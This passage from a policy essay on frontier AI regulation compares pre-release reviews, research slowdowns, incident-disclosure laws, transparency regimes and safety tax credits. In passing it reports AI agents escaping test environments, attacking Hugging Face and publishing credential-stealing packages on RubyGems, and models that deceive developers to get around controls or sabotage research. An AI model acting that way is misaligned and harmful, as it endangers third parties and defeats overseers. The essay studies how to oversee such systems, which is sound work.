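The deadline weakens the review further. If five developers submit models in the same month and CAISI has enough staff to finish only three evaluations on time, the other two models can go on sale without a completed evaluation, and their developers face no penalty. A company that expected a bad report could time its submission for a busy month.

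The institute suggests giving a late examiner a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. A 30-day extension would postpone about $200 million of Developer A's sales. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly half that, $100 million a year, for all of CAISI, so hiring more examiners would be much cheaper than making developers wait. Developers could pay for the extra examiners through fees. According to *Certified Safe*, fees from regulated companies cover slightly more than half of what the FDA spends on the safety of medical products.

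OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53. The institute also warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working tests, developers' state obligations would end before any federal ones took effect.

Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's draft bill, discussed earlier, would make this harder by requiring the government to persuade a federal judge first.

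### Slowing the research itself

A review before release does little to control how a company uses a new model internally. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the US government to slow frontier research directly, beginning with the easiest to enforce.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Examiners would only have to check how companies use their chips, not whether any particular model is dangerous. Companies could still prepare training data for later, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run. The project describes the pause as a stopgap until companies can resume training under other rules, such as minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for transparent safety research.

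Another option is to let a company use a model for AI research only after at least nine months have passed since the model finished training. The model would not have to pass a test. Customers would probably get new models before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more time to respond. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

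This rule has more effect when progress is faster. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 41% as long as the newest model's. If it doubles every four months, the figure is about 21%. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

Auditors would still have to judge which tasks count as AI research and whether to make exceptions for safety work and testing. The rule also makes no distinction between a safe nine-month-old model and a dangerous one.

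The project's preferred long-term option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely a company's operations were to cause an existential catastrophe over a set period. The government would combine their estimates and require each company to keep its estimated risk below a limit. A company over the limit might have to withdraw a misbehaving model or switch to safer methods, while one with a strong safety case could move faster.

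The project illustrates this with a limit of roughly 1% a month on each company's risk of catastrophe. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would run 54 such risks. If the risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. This is close to the 40% risk of an irreversible AI takeover in the project's example, compared with 75% at full speed. The project calls the 1% limit "enormously high" and notes that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1% to illustrate what the US might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

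Such a limit is only as reliable as the risk estimates. If an assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.8%, nobody can easily show that it should have been 2%. According to the project, companies will probably press assessors for lower figures, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on compute is cruder, but it applies to every company equally and is easier to verify. The risk cap therefore makes more sense as a later addition than as the first rule in a new scheme.

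### When the reviewer is late

The designs differ most in what happens after a failure or a missed deadline.

| Design | Who decides | What follows a failure | What follows a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rolling Thresholds* | The regulator | The model stays off the market; if every new model fails, the size limit does not rise | The regulator must keep to the calendar, but the plan gives no fallback |
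| *Certified Safe* | The agency's board | More evidence, a changed model or a narrower use | The model waits, because release requires approval |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer | The developer may release the model but must publish the findings | The developer may release the model without penalty |
| Pause | The government | No individual test | The pause lasts until the government lifts it |
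| Nine-month rule | Nobody; the model's age settles it | No individual test | Researchers can use the model after nine months |
| Cap on risk | The government, using assessors' estimates | The company must reduce its risk | The proposal does not say |

A 1938 US law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

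If an examiner misses a deadline, an AI law could let the model's preliminary test results determine what happens next. If the model scored well below the dangerous level, the developer could release it. If it scored near or above that level, the developer would have to wait, and the examiner would get one extension of fixed length. After that, a senior official would have to decide whether to allow the release, and publish the reasons. This would keep harmless models from getting stuck in a queue without letting the most dangerous ones be released because an agency was short of staff.

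### How a limit builds up an overhang

An overhang is unused progress in chips and algorithms that builds up under a limit and allows a jump when the limit ends. Suppose the limit on training compute triples every year, while developers would otherwise increase their compute fivefold. After three years, the limit is 27 times its original level, but unrestricted compute would have reached 125 times that level. The gap is

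125 / 27 ≈ 4.6

If the government then removed the limit, a developer could soon train a model with 4.6 times as much compute as before. That increase would have taken about 17 months at the pace the limit allowed.

A complete freeze can create the same gap much sooner. Without any limit, developers would have reached 27 times the original compute in just over two years, so the slower schedule delayed them by about eleven and a half months. A freeze of that length would also leave them 4.6 times behind. Under these assumptions, the size of the overhang depends on the total delay, and a freeze and a gradual limit differ mainly in when the extra time comes.

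*Rolling Thresholds* claims that its proposal avoids overhangs because a new limit follows each stop. These limits prevent a sudden jump only while they remain in force. If they rise more slowly than developers' ability to buy and use compute, the gap between the two keeps growing. In this example, the regulator could close the gap in just over two years by letting the limit rise tenfold a year. But each annual step would then be more than three times as large as before, and tests designed for the previous generation would be less reliable.

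A growing overhang also makes the limit harder to enforce. As Calero explains, reaching the forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and those that break the limit gain more. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP at more than $150 million and projected that it would drop to $1 million by 2028.

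A limit that lasts for years may slow this process, because if developers need fewer chips, manufacturers have less money and experience to put into better ones. But AI companies already want more chips than they can get, so demand might stay high even under a limit. Calero does not claim to know how large these effects would be.

### The case against short pauses

Calero objects to a six-month pause because it would probably end before what he calls the critical window opens, and so would not make that window longer. The critical window is the period shortly before models become dangerous. Safety work is most useful then because researchers can study systems similar to the ones they are worried about and use capable AI to help.

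Suppose the window runs from 25 to 125 times today's training compute. With fivefold annual growth, developers enter it after two years and leave a year later, so researchers have twelve months. A six-month pause today delays both dates by six months, so the window is still twelve months long.

A pause before the window opens could shorten the window, because developers may then move faster than usual, using chips and algorithms that improved during the pause. If their compute grows sevenfold a year until they are back on their original path, they pass through the window in about ten months. If the government instead does nothing until the window opens and then limits compute growth to threefold a year, researchers get about seventeen and a half months.

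Calero allows that a full pause could be right if the danger appears suddenly at a certain level of capability, if there are no reliable warning signs, or if a slowdown would not leave enough time to prepare. A pause could also be right if the problem gets little easier to work on as models approach the dangerous level.

A practical reply to his argument is that governments may not recognise the window in time. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees a milestone has passed, companies may have moved on to something more dangerous. It also argues that slowing down early gives regulators practice and sets a precedent, and that companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. Its team members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would help today, but they all support a moderate trial.

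These arguments support a trial run more strongly than an early pause to gain research time. A short pause may also be worthwhile when there is a specific job to finish, such as repairing a security system. A month of repairs is useful even if the critical window is years away.

### Checkpoints that companies run themselves

Frontier developers already set their own checkpoints. Their safety policies name capabilities that are supposed to trigger a response, such as a report to the government, stricter safeguards or a halt to development. Each company writes its own policy and decides whether its models have reached those capabilities.

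Some of these levels were still vague when *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* compared the policies in September 2025. Anthropic had not said which capabilities would put a model in AI Safety Level 4, one of the risk levels in its policy, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI was the only company to name the tests it would use, but it had not decided what scores would trigger a response, so it could still decide what a result meant after seeing it.

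For a government-run project, the paper recommends requiring a report well before a model reaches the level at which work must stop. Early reports would also help an outside regulator. Suppose Developer A must stop when a model scores 60% on a test of automated AI research. If it must also report any score above 40%, examiners can repeat the test and prepare for a review while the model is still below the limit. If it has no duty to report before 60%, examiners learn of the problem only when work should already have stopped, and they depend on the company to tell them.

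## Deciding what developers disclose, and to whom

Information that helps one reader can be dangerous to share with another. A regulator may need to know where a developer's data centres are and what software they run, but publishing those details would help a thief. An account of how a model escaped from a test environment is probably most useful to rival developers, who may be about to run a similar test.

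Most of what a company could disclose falls into six categories: safety policies, test results, incidents, compute allocation, research methods, and code. Policies usually give away the least to competitors and code the most, since a competitor can run it. The possible readers are the regulator, an outside auditor, other developers, and the public. Anyone designing a reward has to match each kind of information with a reader and exclude whatever the law already requires, because rewarding a company for a report it must file anyway achieves nothing.

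### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

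When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer, meaning one with more revenue, must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties as California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original bill with California's wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, available in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs from California's mainly in its deadlines.

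| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Public | By the day of release | Same |
| Summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | State regulator | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
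| Critical safety incident | State regulator | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Incident that poses an imminent danger to life | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Owners and contact details | State regulator | Not required | Every two years, or when they change |

California and New York exempt the reports on incidents and internal use from their open-records laws, so the public does not see them. Instead, the regulators will publish a yearly summary of incidents without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

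The definition of an incident is narrow. In both states, a company must report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it leads to death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends changes to the California law alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The group points out that a developer cannot confidently judge whether deception shows such an increase in risk, and that the law will often not cover an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and attacks another company.

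The reports can contain little information. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The company may add to its report later but does not have to. The quarterly summaries cover only the assessments the company chose to carry out, so a company that looks less closely at its internal risks has less to report.

In the EU, reports of serious incidents go to the European Commission's AI Office. Separate rules cover technical documentation and training data. Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished products and never adapted it to the models behind them, which leaves a gap in the incident rule. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

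OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it is not clear that it had to. The only category of reportable incident that plausibly fits is harm to property, which seems to cover only physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The guidelines are not binding, but LawAI finds the Commission's reading persuasive because the rule is meant to keep regulators informed.

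The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part, so the AI Office has stronger grounds to require a report. An incident involving only internal models might go unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

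### What is left for a reward to buy

Developer A would have to file everything in the table. A reward could still encourage it to disclose full test results instead of summaries, the code behind those tests, accounts of near misses, a breakdown of its compute, and its safety methods.

California may require some disclosures that are now voluntary. The state's Executive Order N-9-26 directs officials to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents that covers cases like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI wants the state to go further and require reports on near misses, on theft of model weights even if no one is hurt, and on incidents involving any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold. If a reward law listed near-miss reports and California then made them compulsory, the government would be paying developers to do what the law already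 required. A safer reward law would cover only disclosure "not otherwise required", so that payments stop once a disclosure becomes mandatory.

Developers should be required to disclose incidents and the results of checkpoint tests, rather than rewarded for doing so. If a company turns down a payment for reporting that its model was stolen, everyone else is left exposed, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to turn it down. A reward makes more sense for methods and code, because a company that keeps a useful technique to itself withholds a benefit without concealing a danger.

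### Giving different readers different information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), by a team from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, proposed a general rule for who should receive which information. It noted that the main public database of AI incidents held more than 2,000 reports but covered only harms that had already happened, not near misses or weaknesses that could cause harm later.

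Under the proposal, only government would receive the details of how a company builds and uses its models: architecture, data, compute, training methods and plans for upcoming runs. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards, including when they failed.

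Suppose one of Developer A's coding agents escapes from a test environment through a flaw in software that other companies also use. Rivals and outside experts would learn about the flaw and what the agent did. The government would also learn how Developer A trained the agent and how much compute it used to do so. The other companies could then repair their own systems without learning how to build Developer A's model.

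Under this graded arrangement, called "differential disclosure", a developer receives information from the others only if it contributes its own. This gives companies a reason to join and prevents those that stay out from benefiting without contributing. To protect reputations, the reports that go to rivals and experts could leave out the company's name, although rivals might recognise the company from the tests it ran. The government would always know the company's identity.

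Companies could also commit themselves by paying a bond when they join and getting it back in instalments as long as they report in good faith. If Developer A paid in $60 million and got back $5 million a month, leaving after four months would cost it $40 million. That is less than a day's revenue for a company of its size, so the bond would have to be much larger to deter it from leaving.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reports should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a certain capability. Checkpoints would settle this, because the company could file its report when the checkpoint review begins.

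The groups of information are harder to keep apart. A technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard, so rivals would see it, but it also makes the model more useful, which suggests that only the government should see it. The authors acknowledge this overlap and give examples instead of a definition.

Another problem is that their examples grade information by its commercial value more than by its danger. In the biosecurity list, the papers and datasets used in training stay with government, but government, participating developers and experts all receive test results showing that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. If a rival's staff leaked the dataset list, Developer A would lose some of its advantage, but if they leaked the test results, a terrorist could learn which model to use.

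The authors suggest sending evidence of dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies and requiring the experts to have strong security. It would be sensible to apply the same limits to developers. Rivals could learn that a model had passed a dangerous level and how the company responded, while the detailed results would go to a biosecurity agency.

Under the proposal, a government body that receives disclosures must be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it, and stay independent of the industry. A regulator that cannot keep secrets would itself be a risk, since it would hold every frontier developer's training plans in one place.

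### Who decides what to black out

Published documents are almost always incomplete. Both state laws let a company remove material to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it needs to protect, and keep the full version for five years.

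The developer makes the first decision about what to disclose. If it removes two pages about its monitoring system and cites cybersecurity, readers can't tell whether those pages described a weakness that hackers could use or a test that the system failed. The stored unredacted copy helps an investigator who already has a reason to ask for it, perhaps years after the model's release.

The testing organisation METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. According to a METR staff member writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, every question to the companies had to have an obvious connection to that risk, so the researchers had to work out their argument before seeing the evidence. One permitted question was whether any model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said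 that none of theirs did. The researchers could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed problems that no one had thought of.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could then decide what METR had to leave out of its report. For months, only a very small group inside METR could discuss the material. When the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many new considerations. In a related exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences without being able to tell his manager how it was going.

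This is one person's account, and it comes from an organisation that wants more access, but it points to a problem with secrecy that is easy to overlook. An honest answer to a narrow question may leave out the most important fact, and a few people who can't consult anyone are likely to miss things. A disclosure rule could reduce the problem by letting auditors see everything first and leaving decisions about redactions until they want to publish. It could also let them consult a named group of outside specialists under the same duty of secrecy.

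### Publishing safety research instead of defining it

The AI Futures Project would give auditors the final say over redactions as part of its transparent safety compute minimum, the required share of compute for published safety research. The project credits the idea to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

The share of compute would start at around 5%. The company would publish the results of everything it ran on that compute, along with all the code except for categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could ask third-party auditors, who would decide case by case and could see the complete records. The auditors would have instructions to make sure any progress in capability was published. Once the rules seemed to be producing safety research without too much capability research, the government would raise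 the share to about 25%.

For Developer A, 5% of compute is $500 million a year, more than the $400 million it now spends on safety research. The full 25% would be $2.5 billion. Companies could instead donate the compute to outside safety non-profits, which would help a developer with more spare chips than its own safety researchers could use.

A publication requirement would appeal to a regulator because checking whether a company has published its work is much easier than deciding whether the work is about safety. Suppose Developer A wants to use $50 million of the required compute on a method that makes training more efficient. The method would save it $60 million. But if it has to publish, rivals will use the method too, and the added competition will reduce its profit by $65 million, leaving it $5 million worse off. It would do better to run a safety project that brought in even a little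 goodwill.

Developer A has to use the compute either way, so the deterrent depends on whether rivals can use what it publishes. Suppose the efficient method only works with an architecture that Developer A has permission to keep secret. Rivals can then do little with the published part, so Developer A loses only $10 million in profit to them and comes out $50 million ahead by calling the method safety research. This is why the auditors' instructions about capability progress matter so much. Under this rule, auditors still have to recognise capability research, but mainly when a company asks to keep something secret.

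Starting at 5% limits the damage if the rules don't work. The AI Futures Project wants the first share to be small enough that losing all of it to capability research would be tolerable. If Developer A were spending half its compute, or $5 billion, on capability, misusing the entire 5% minimum would increase its capability spending by a tenth.

Developer A could gain much more by disguising safety compute if the required share were 25%. The project would combine that share with a requirement to use 70% of compute for outside customers, which would leave Developer A 5%, or $500 million, for capability research. If it disguised all its safety compute as well, it would have $3 billion for capability, six times the intended amount. Even if Developer A didn't cheat, the project assumes in its modelling that its safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, equivalent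 to about a fifth of the safety compute.

The rule's biggest drawback is that it could push safety research away from the models that need it most. Suppose Developer A's safety team has an idea for detecting deception by reading the internal signals of its newest model. Testing the idea properly requires the code that runs that model, which the company does not want to publish. The team may instead test it on an older model or a freely available one, and the result may not hold for the newest model.

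The company could redact the parts of the code that describe the model's design and still publish the detection method and the results. Outside researchers could then try the method on other models, though they could not repeat the original experiment. But each such exception makes it a little easier to hide capability research, and the AI Futures Project says it is unsure where to draw the line. A tax credit that required publication would involve the same trade-off.

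The project also considers a version without publication. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company's own models would gain from any capability insights, and the government would adjust the required share to account for that gain. Researchers could work freely on production models, but the regulator would again have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, and other companies would learn nothing.

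Most of this uncertainty is about how companies and auditors would behave, so a trial would be more informative than further analysis. The project recommends a pilot with a safety share of roughly 5% to 20%, and expects it to do more immediate good than any other pilot it suggests. A regulator could track how often companies asked for redactions, how many requests auditors approved, and whether safety teams stopped using the newest models. If most requests concerned architecture, for instance, the regulator could settle them with one general rule.

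### From full publication to a sealed laboratory

The AI Futures Project goes much further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and under joint supervision. Any transparency rules under the plan would have to let each government verify what the other was doing without trusting it, protect model weights from theft by hostile states, and let the public keep using advanced models. *Plan A* compares several ways of meeting these requirements.

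Their preferred option is total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation, but withhold the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items. Anyone could buy compute inside the research data centres, run experiments on partly trained models, and see the results of everyone else's experiments.

To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second, with buyers bidding for the bandwidth. This would constrain ordinary research more than it might seem, yet a thief using the whole connection could still copy out a model with 200 billion weights, stored at one byte each, in a little over two days. The plan therefore also relies on a rule that puts a copy of everything that leaves into a public record. A thief would then have to disguise the weights or take them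 out very slowly.

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site along with the computers, watched by American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave the site once both governments had approved and redacted them. Finished models could go to the data centres that serve customers, and the researchers could go home. The strictest option, algorithmic security, would keep the researchers and auditors on the site and stop them communicating with anyone outside, so only the models would leave. The paper treats a ban on research that needs large amounts of compute as part of a different plan, since no new models would appear under it.

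They estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. They call these figures very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite experts to make better forecasts. The estimate for total transparency is well below 100%, presumably because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would remain private.

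If the estimates are roughly right, confining researchers accounts for most of the secrecy. Moving from full publication to a guarded site with edited reports reduces the leak by only 20 percentage points. Keeping the researchers inside reduces it by another 33, because anyone who goes home can carry an important idea in their head. Few researchers would accept confinement, and if only one company imposed it, that company would probably lose its staff to rivals.

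The authors see the choice as a trade-off between secret AI projects and bad regulation. Publishing more gives hidden projects more to copy, but if companies publish less, governments have to rely more on company employees to explain the technology, and those employees have an obvious interest in the outcome. The authors think bad regulation is the bigger danger, so they prefer total transparency. They would deal with leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new algorithms, so there is less to steal.

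They also think publication would weaken the race between companies. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words, which makes misbehaviour easier to spot. A model that reasoned in a form people cannot read might be more capable, so each company has a reason to work on one in case a rival builds it first. If all research were public, a company would know that its rivals were not secretly building such a model, and it could not keep the advantage if it built one itself. At present outsiders have only the companies' word on this, as METR did.

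Total transparency could discourage research that makes a company look bad. If Developer A suspects that its model lies to users, and has to publish every experiment as it runs, its managers may prefer not to investigate. In a filtered regime, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the result. The authors also expect the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose total transparency. The METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence would welcome it, because outside scientists could look at everything and discuss it with anyone from the first day. However, the staff member expects the world to have to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditors.

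None of these estimates applies directly to a national scheme, because they assume an international agreement that restricts what everyone does with the published algorithms. The filtered regime also assumes Chinese auditors on site. Without an agreement, an American law requiring total transparency would give the research to developers in other countries who faced no limits. The law might also conflict with constitutional limits on forced disclosure. The AI Futures Project accepts that publishing everything is less desirable if the US acts alone, but says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway. Its proposals for domestic law therefore cover only safety research.

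### Matching the information to the reader

A country acting alone can use several levels of disclosure at once. Developer A could give the regulator its plans for a training run before the checkpoint, show auditors the complete test results during the review, warn rivals about a flaw that affects them, and publish its safety methods afterwards. Only publishing the safety methods needs a reward, since the regulator can require the other disclosures as a condition of passing the checkpoint.

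| Level of disclosure | Information it suits | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | Training plans, compute use, risks from internal use | Examiners can prepare without helping rivals | Officials may not understand the material or keep it safe |
| Auditors with full access | Complete test results, original versions of redacted documents | Outsiders can find problems that the company did not mention | A small group working in secret may miss things |
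| Participating developers and experts | Incidents, near misses, failed safeguards | Companies can fix a shared weakness before it causes harm | Details of dangerous capabilities may reach the wrong people |
| Public, with redactions chosen by the company | Safety policies, summaries of risk assessments | Anyone can compare companies and criticise them | The company may remove the most important parts |
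| Public, with redactions approved by auditors | Safety methods, results and most of the code | Others can reuse the work, and relabelling pays less | Researchers may avoid testing the newest models |
| Public, covering nearly all research | All algorithms, code and experiments, under an international agreement | Outside scientists can check every claim, and secret races lose their point | Hidden projects can copy most new algorithms |

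## Tax credits for published safety research

Two American proposals, neither of which has become law, would use the tax code to pay developers for safety research. The first, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would reward only companies that publish their findings. The second, by two law professors, would also give a credit to customers who buy certified AI systems and take back tax benefits from developers whose systems prove unsafe.

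### A credit for spending more than last year

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation released *AI Security Tax Incentive*, which proposes a tax credit worth 25% of a developer's spending on qualifying research. To receive it, a developer would have to spend more on that research than it did the year before, publish the findings, and maintain a publicly available safety policy. It could redact findings for security reasons.

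The proposal lists eight qualifying areas of research: governance, security against attack, safety (robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), alignment (making systems act on human values), bias and fairness, transparency, data privacy, and how people and AI work together. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit and could consult technical agencies on the definitions. The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and make Congress decide whether to renew it.

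The case for a subsidy is that developers may otherwise do too little safety research. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the fee. A safer model reduces the businesses' accident costs, so they will pay more for it. But the supplier gets only a share of the saving, so it may spend too little on safety.

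Suppose a safety project costs Developer A $36 million and saves its customers $60 million, half of which it can recover through higher fees. Without a tax credit, it would lose $6 million on the project. A 25% credit would cut the cost to $27 million, so the project would make a profit of $3 million.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. A catastrophe would also harm people who are not customers, so the market probably rewards work on preventing catastrophes even less than work on preventing everyday failures.

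The group also points to OpenAI, which reportedly rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's limit for harmful persuasion. A research credit would not have helped much, because OpenAI needed more time before the launch, which a checkpoint provides.

Two of the conditions need improvement. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so requiring one for the credit adds little. The proposal also lets the agencies set the standard for publication. Unless they require code and full results, a company could spend $50 million on a project, publish a ten-page summary and collect the credit.

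### What Developer A could claim

The value of the credit depends on two points that the group's documents leave unclear. The first is whether the 25% applies to all spending on qualifying research or only to the increase over the previous year. The formal proposal says that spending must exceed the previous year's, which could mean either that a company must spend more to qualify or that the credit covers only the increase. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, applies the 25% to all $40 million that a hypothetical company, Matrix, spends on qualifying research.

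Haykel is also unclear about whether the benefit is a credit, calling it one but then describing Matrix's $10 million as tax-exempt income. At a 21% tax rate, that exemption would save Matrix only $2.1 million.

*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested another form, in which a company could deduct an extra 50% of its safety costs from taxable income. The post presents this as a rough idea, but it is useful for comparison. Developer A spends $400 million on safety research this year, up from $300 million, and could claim the following amounts.

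| Form of the benefit | On all $400 million | On the $100 million increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit | $100 million | $25 million |
| Extra deduction of 50% | $42 million | $10.5 million |
| 25% treated as tax-exempt income | $21 million | $5.25 million |

The largest figure is 19 times the smallest, so a bill would have to settle both points in its text.

### Why last year's spending is a poor baseline

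If the credit covers only the increase in spending, each dollar Developer A adds this year also raises next year's baseline by a dollar. An extra $1 million of research earns a $250,000 credit now but reduces next year's credit by $250,000, provided the company is still increasing its spending. If Developer A uses a 10% annual discount rate, the net gain is about $23,000, which makes the 25% credit worth only 2.3% of the added spending.

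A company that raises its spending to $400 million and keeps it there receives $25 million only once. To collect $25 million every year for ten years, it would have to raise its spending by $100 million every year, reaching $1.3 billion. It could also alternate between $300 million and $500 million and receive $50 million every second year, although its average spending would still be $400 million.

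Congress made the same mistake of using a moving baseline in 1981, when the first US research credit paid 25% of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. In 1989 Congress replaced that baseline with one tied to the company's research and sales in the mid-1980s.

If the credit covers all safety research spending once a company spends more than it did the previous year, Developer A could raise its spending from $400 million to $401 million and receive $100.25 million. The government would pay about $100 for each extra dollar of research, and the company could use the rest of the money as it liked, including on more capable models.

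Giving cash to a relatively careful developer may not make the industry safer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) modeled competing developers and found that subsidizing one of them often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often reduce safety if it is only somewhat more so. The model is about the price of compute, so it applies most directly to the part of a credit that pays for research the company would have done anyway.

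A fixed baseline would avoid most of these problems. If Congress set Developer A's baseline at $300 million for all ten years, steady spending of $400 million would earn a credit of $25 million a year, and each extra dollar would earn 25 cents without reducing later credits. The baseline would need to rise with inflation, and a new company would need a different rule because it has no earlier spending to compare against.

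### Companies that owe no tax

An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing to a company in a year when it owes no tax. Suppose Developer A has revenue of $20 billion and costs of $21 billion. It loses $1 billion and owes no federal income tax, so its $100 million credit has no tax to reduce.

If the law made the credit refundable, the Treasury would send Developer A $100 million in cash. Haykel notes that Congress could also let loss-making developers sell their credits. A profitable company might pay $92 million for the right to take $100 million off its own taxes. US law generally lets companies save unused business credits for up to 20 years. If Developer A saved its credit and first owed tax in five years, the credit would be worth about $62 million today, again discounting at 10% a year.

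A developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still lose money while it pays for chips and data centres. Unless the credit is refundable or transferable, the scheme would favour frontier developers that belong to large, profitable technology companies over independent ones, whatever the quality of their safety work. The tax-exempt version has the same flaw, since a company with no taxable income gains nothing from an exemption.

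Refunds make false claims more attractive because a company can collect cash without having paid any tax. Congress could limit this risk by allowing refunds only after the company has published the research.

### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's wider plan

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, argues that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. The companies keep the profits from powerful systems, while the public bears the worst risks. The article calls for tax incentives that make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so that US companies don't lose ground to China.

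Their first tool is a tax credit for safety research, similar to the one from Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed a 2025 draft, it would cover work such as alignment research, tests against deliberate attacks, and methods for understanding how a model reaches its decisions. The draft also suggested letting companies deduct safety investments faster.

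The second tool is a credit for people and businesses that buy certified AI systems. Arbel compares it to tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for the American market. His example is a 10% credit on each token a customer pays for. Certifiers would check, among other things, how well a system resists attacks and deception, and would update the criteria once or twice a year.

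The buyer credit could easily outweigh the research credit. If qualifying customers accounted for half of Developer A's $20 billion in revenue, a 10% credit would be worth $1 billion a year to them. Developer A could keep part of that by raising its prices. It would therefore have equally strong reasons to make its product safer and to press the certifier for a lenient test.

No existing test can measure whether a model deceives people the way a meter measures an appliance's electricity use. The credit would also make AI cheaper and so increase its use, which would spread the faults that testing missed in certified systems. And because a company could pass the tests while keeping its methods secret, the credit would reward transparency only if the certificate required publication.

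Their third tool is recapture, which means taking back tax benefits a company has already received. Narotzki describes it as applying when the company's AI systems cause significant safety failures. The recovered money would fund public safety work. If Developer A had claimed $100 million a year for three years and then caused such a failure, it would owe $300 million.

Recapture has two weaknesses. If it covers only the safety credit, a reckless developer that never claimed the credit has nothing to repay after an accident, while one that did a lot of safety research could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. Extending recapture to ordinary research tax breaks would reach both developers. A company facing a $300 million bill also has a reason to hide the accident. It would be better to take money back for false claims, concealed results or unpublished research, but not for an accident the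 company promptly reports.

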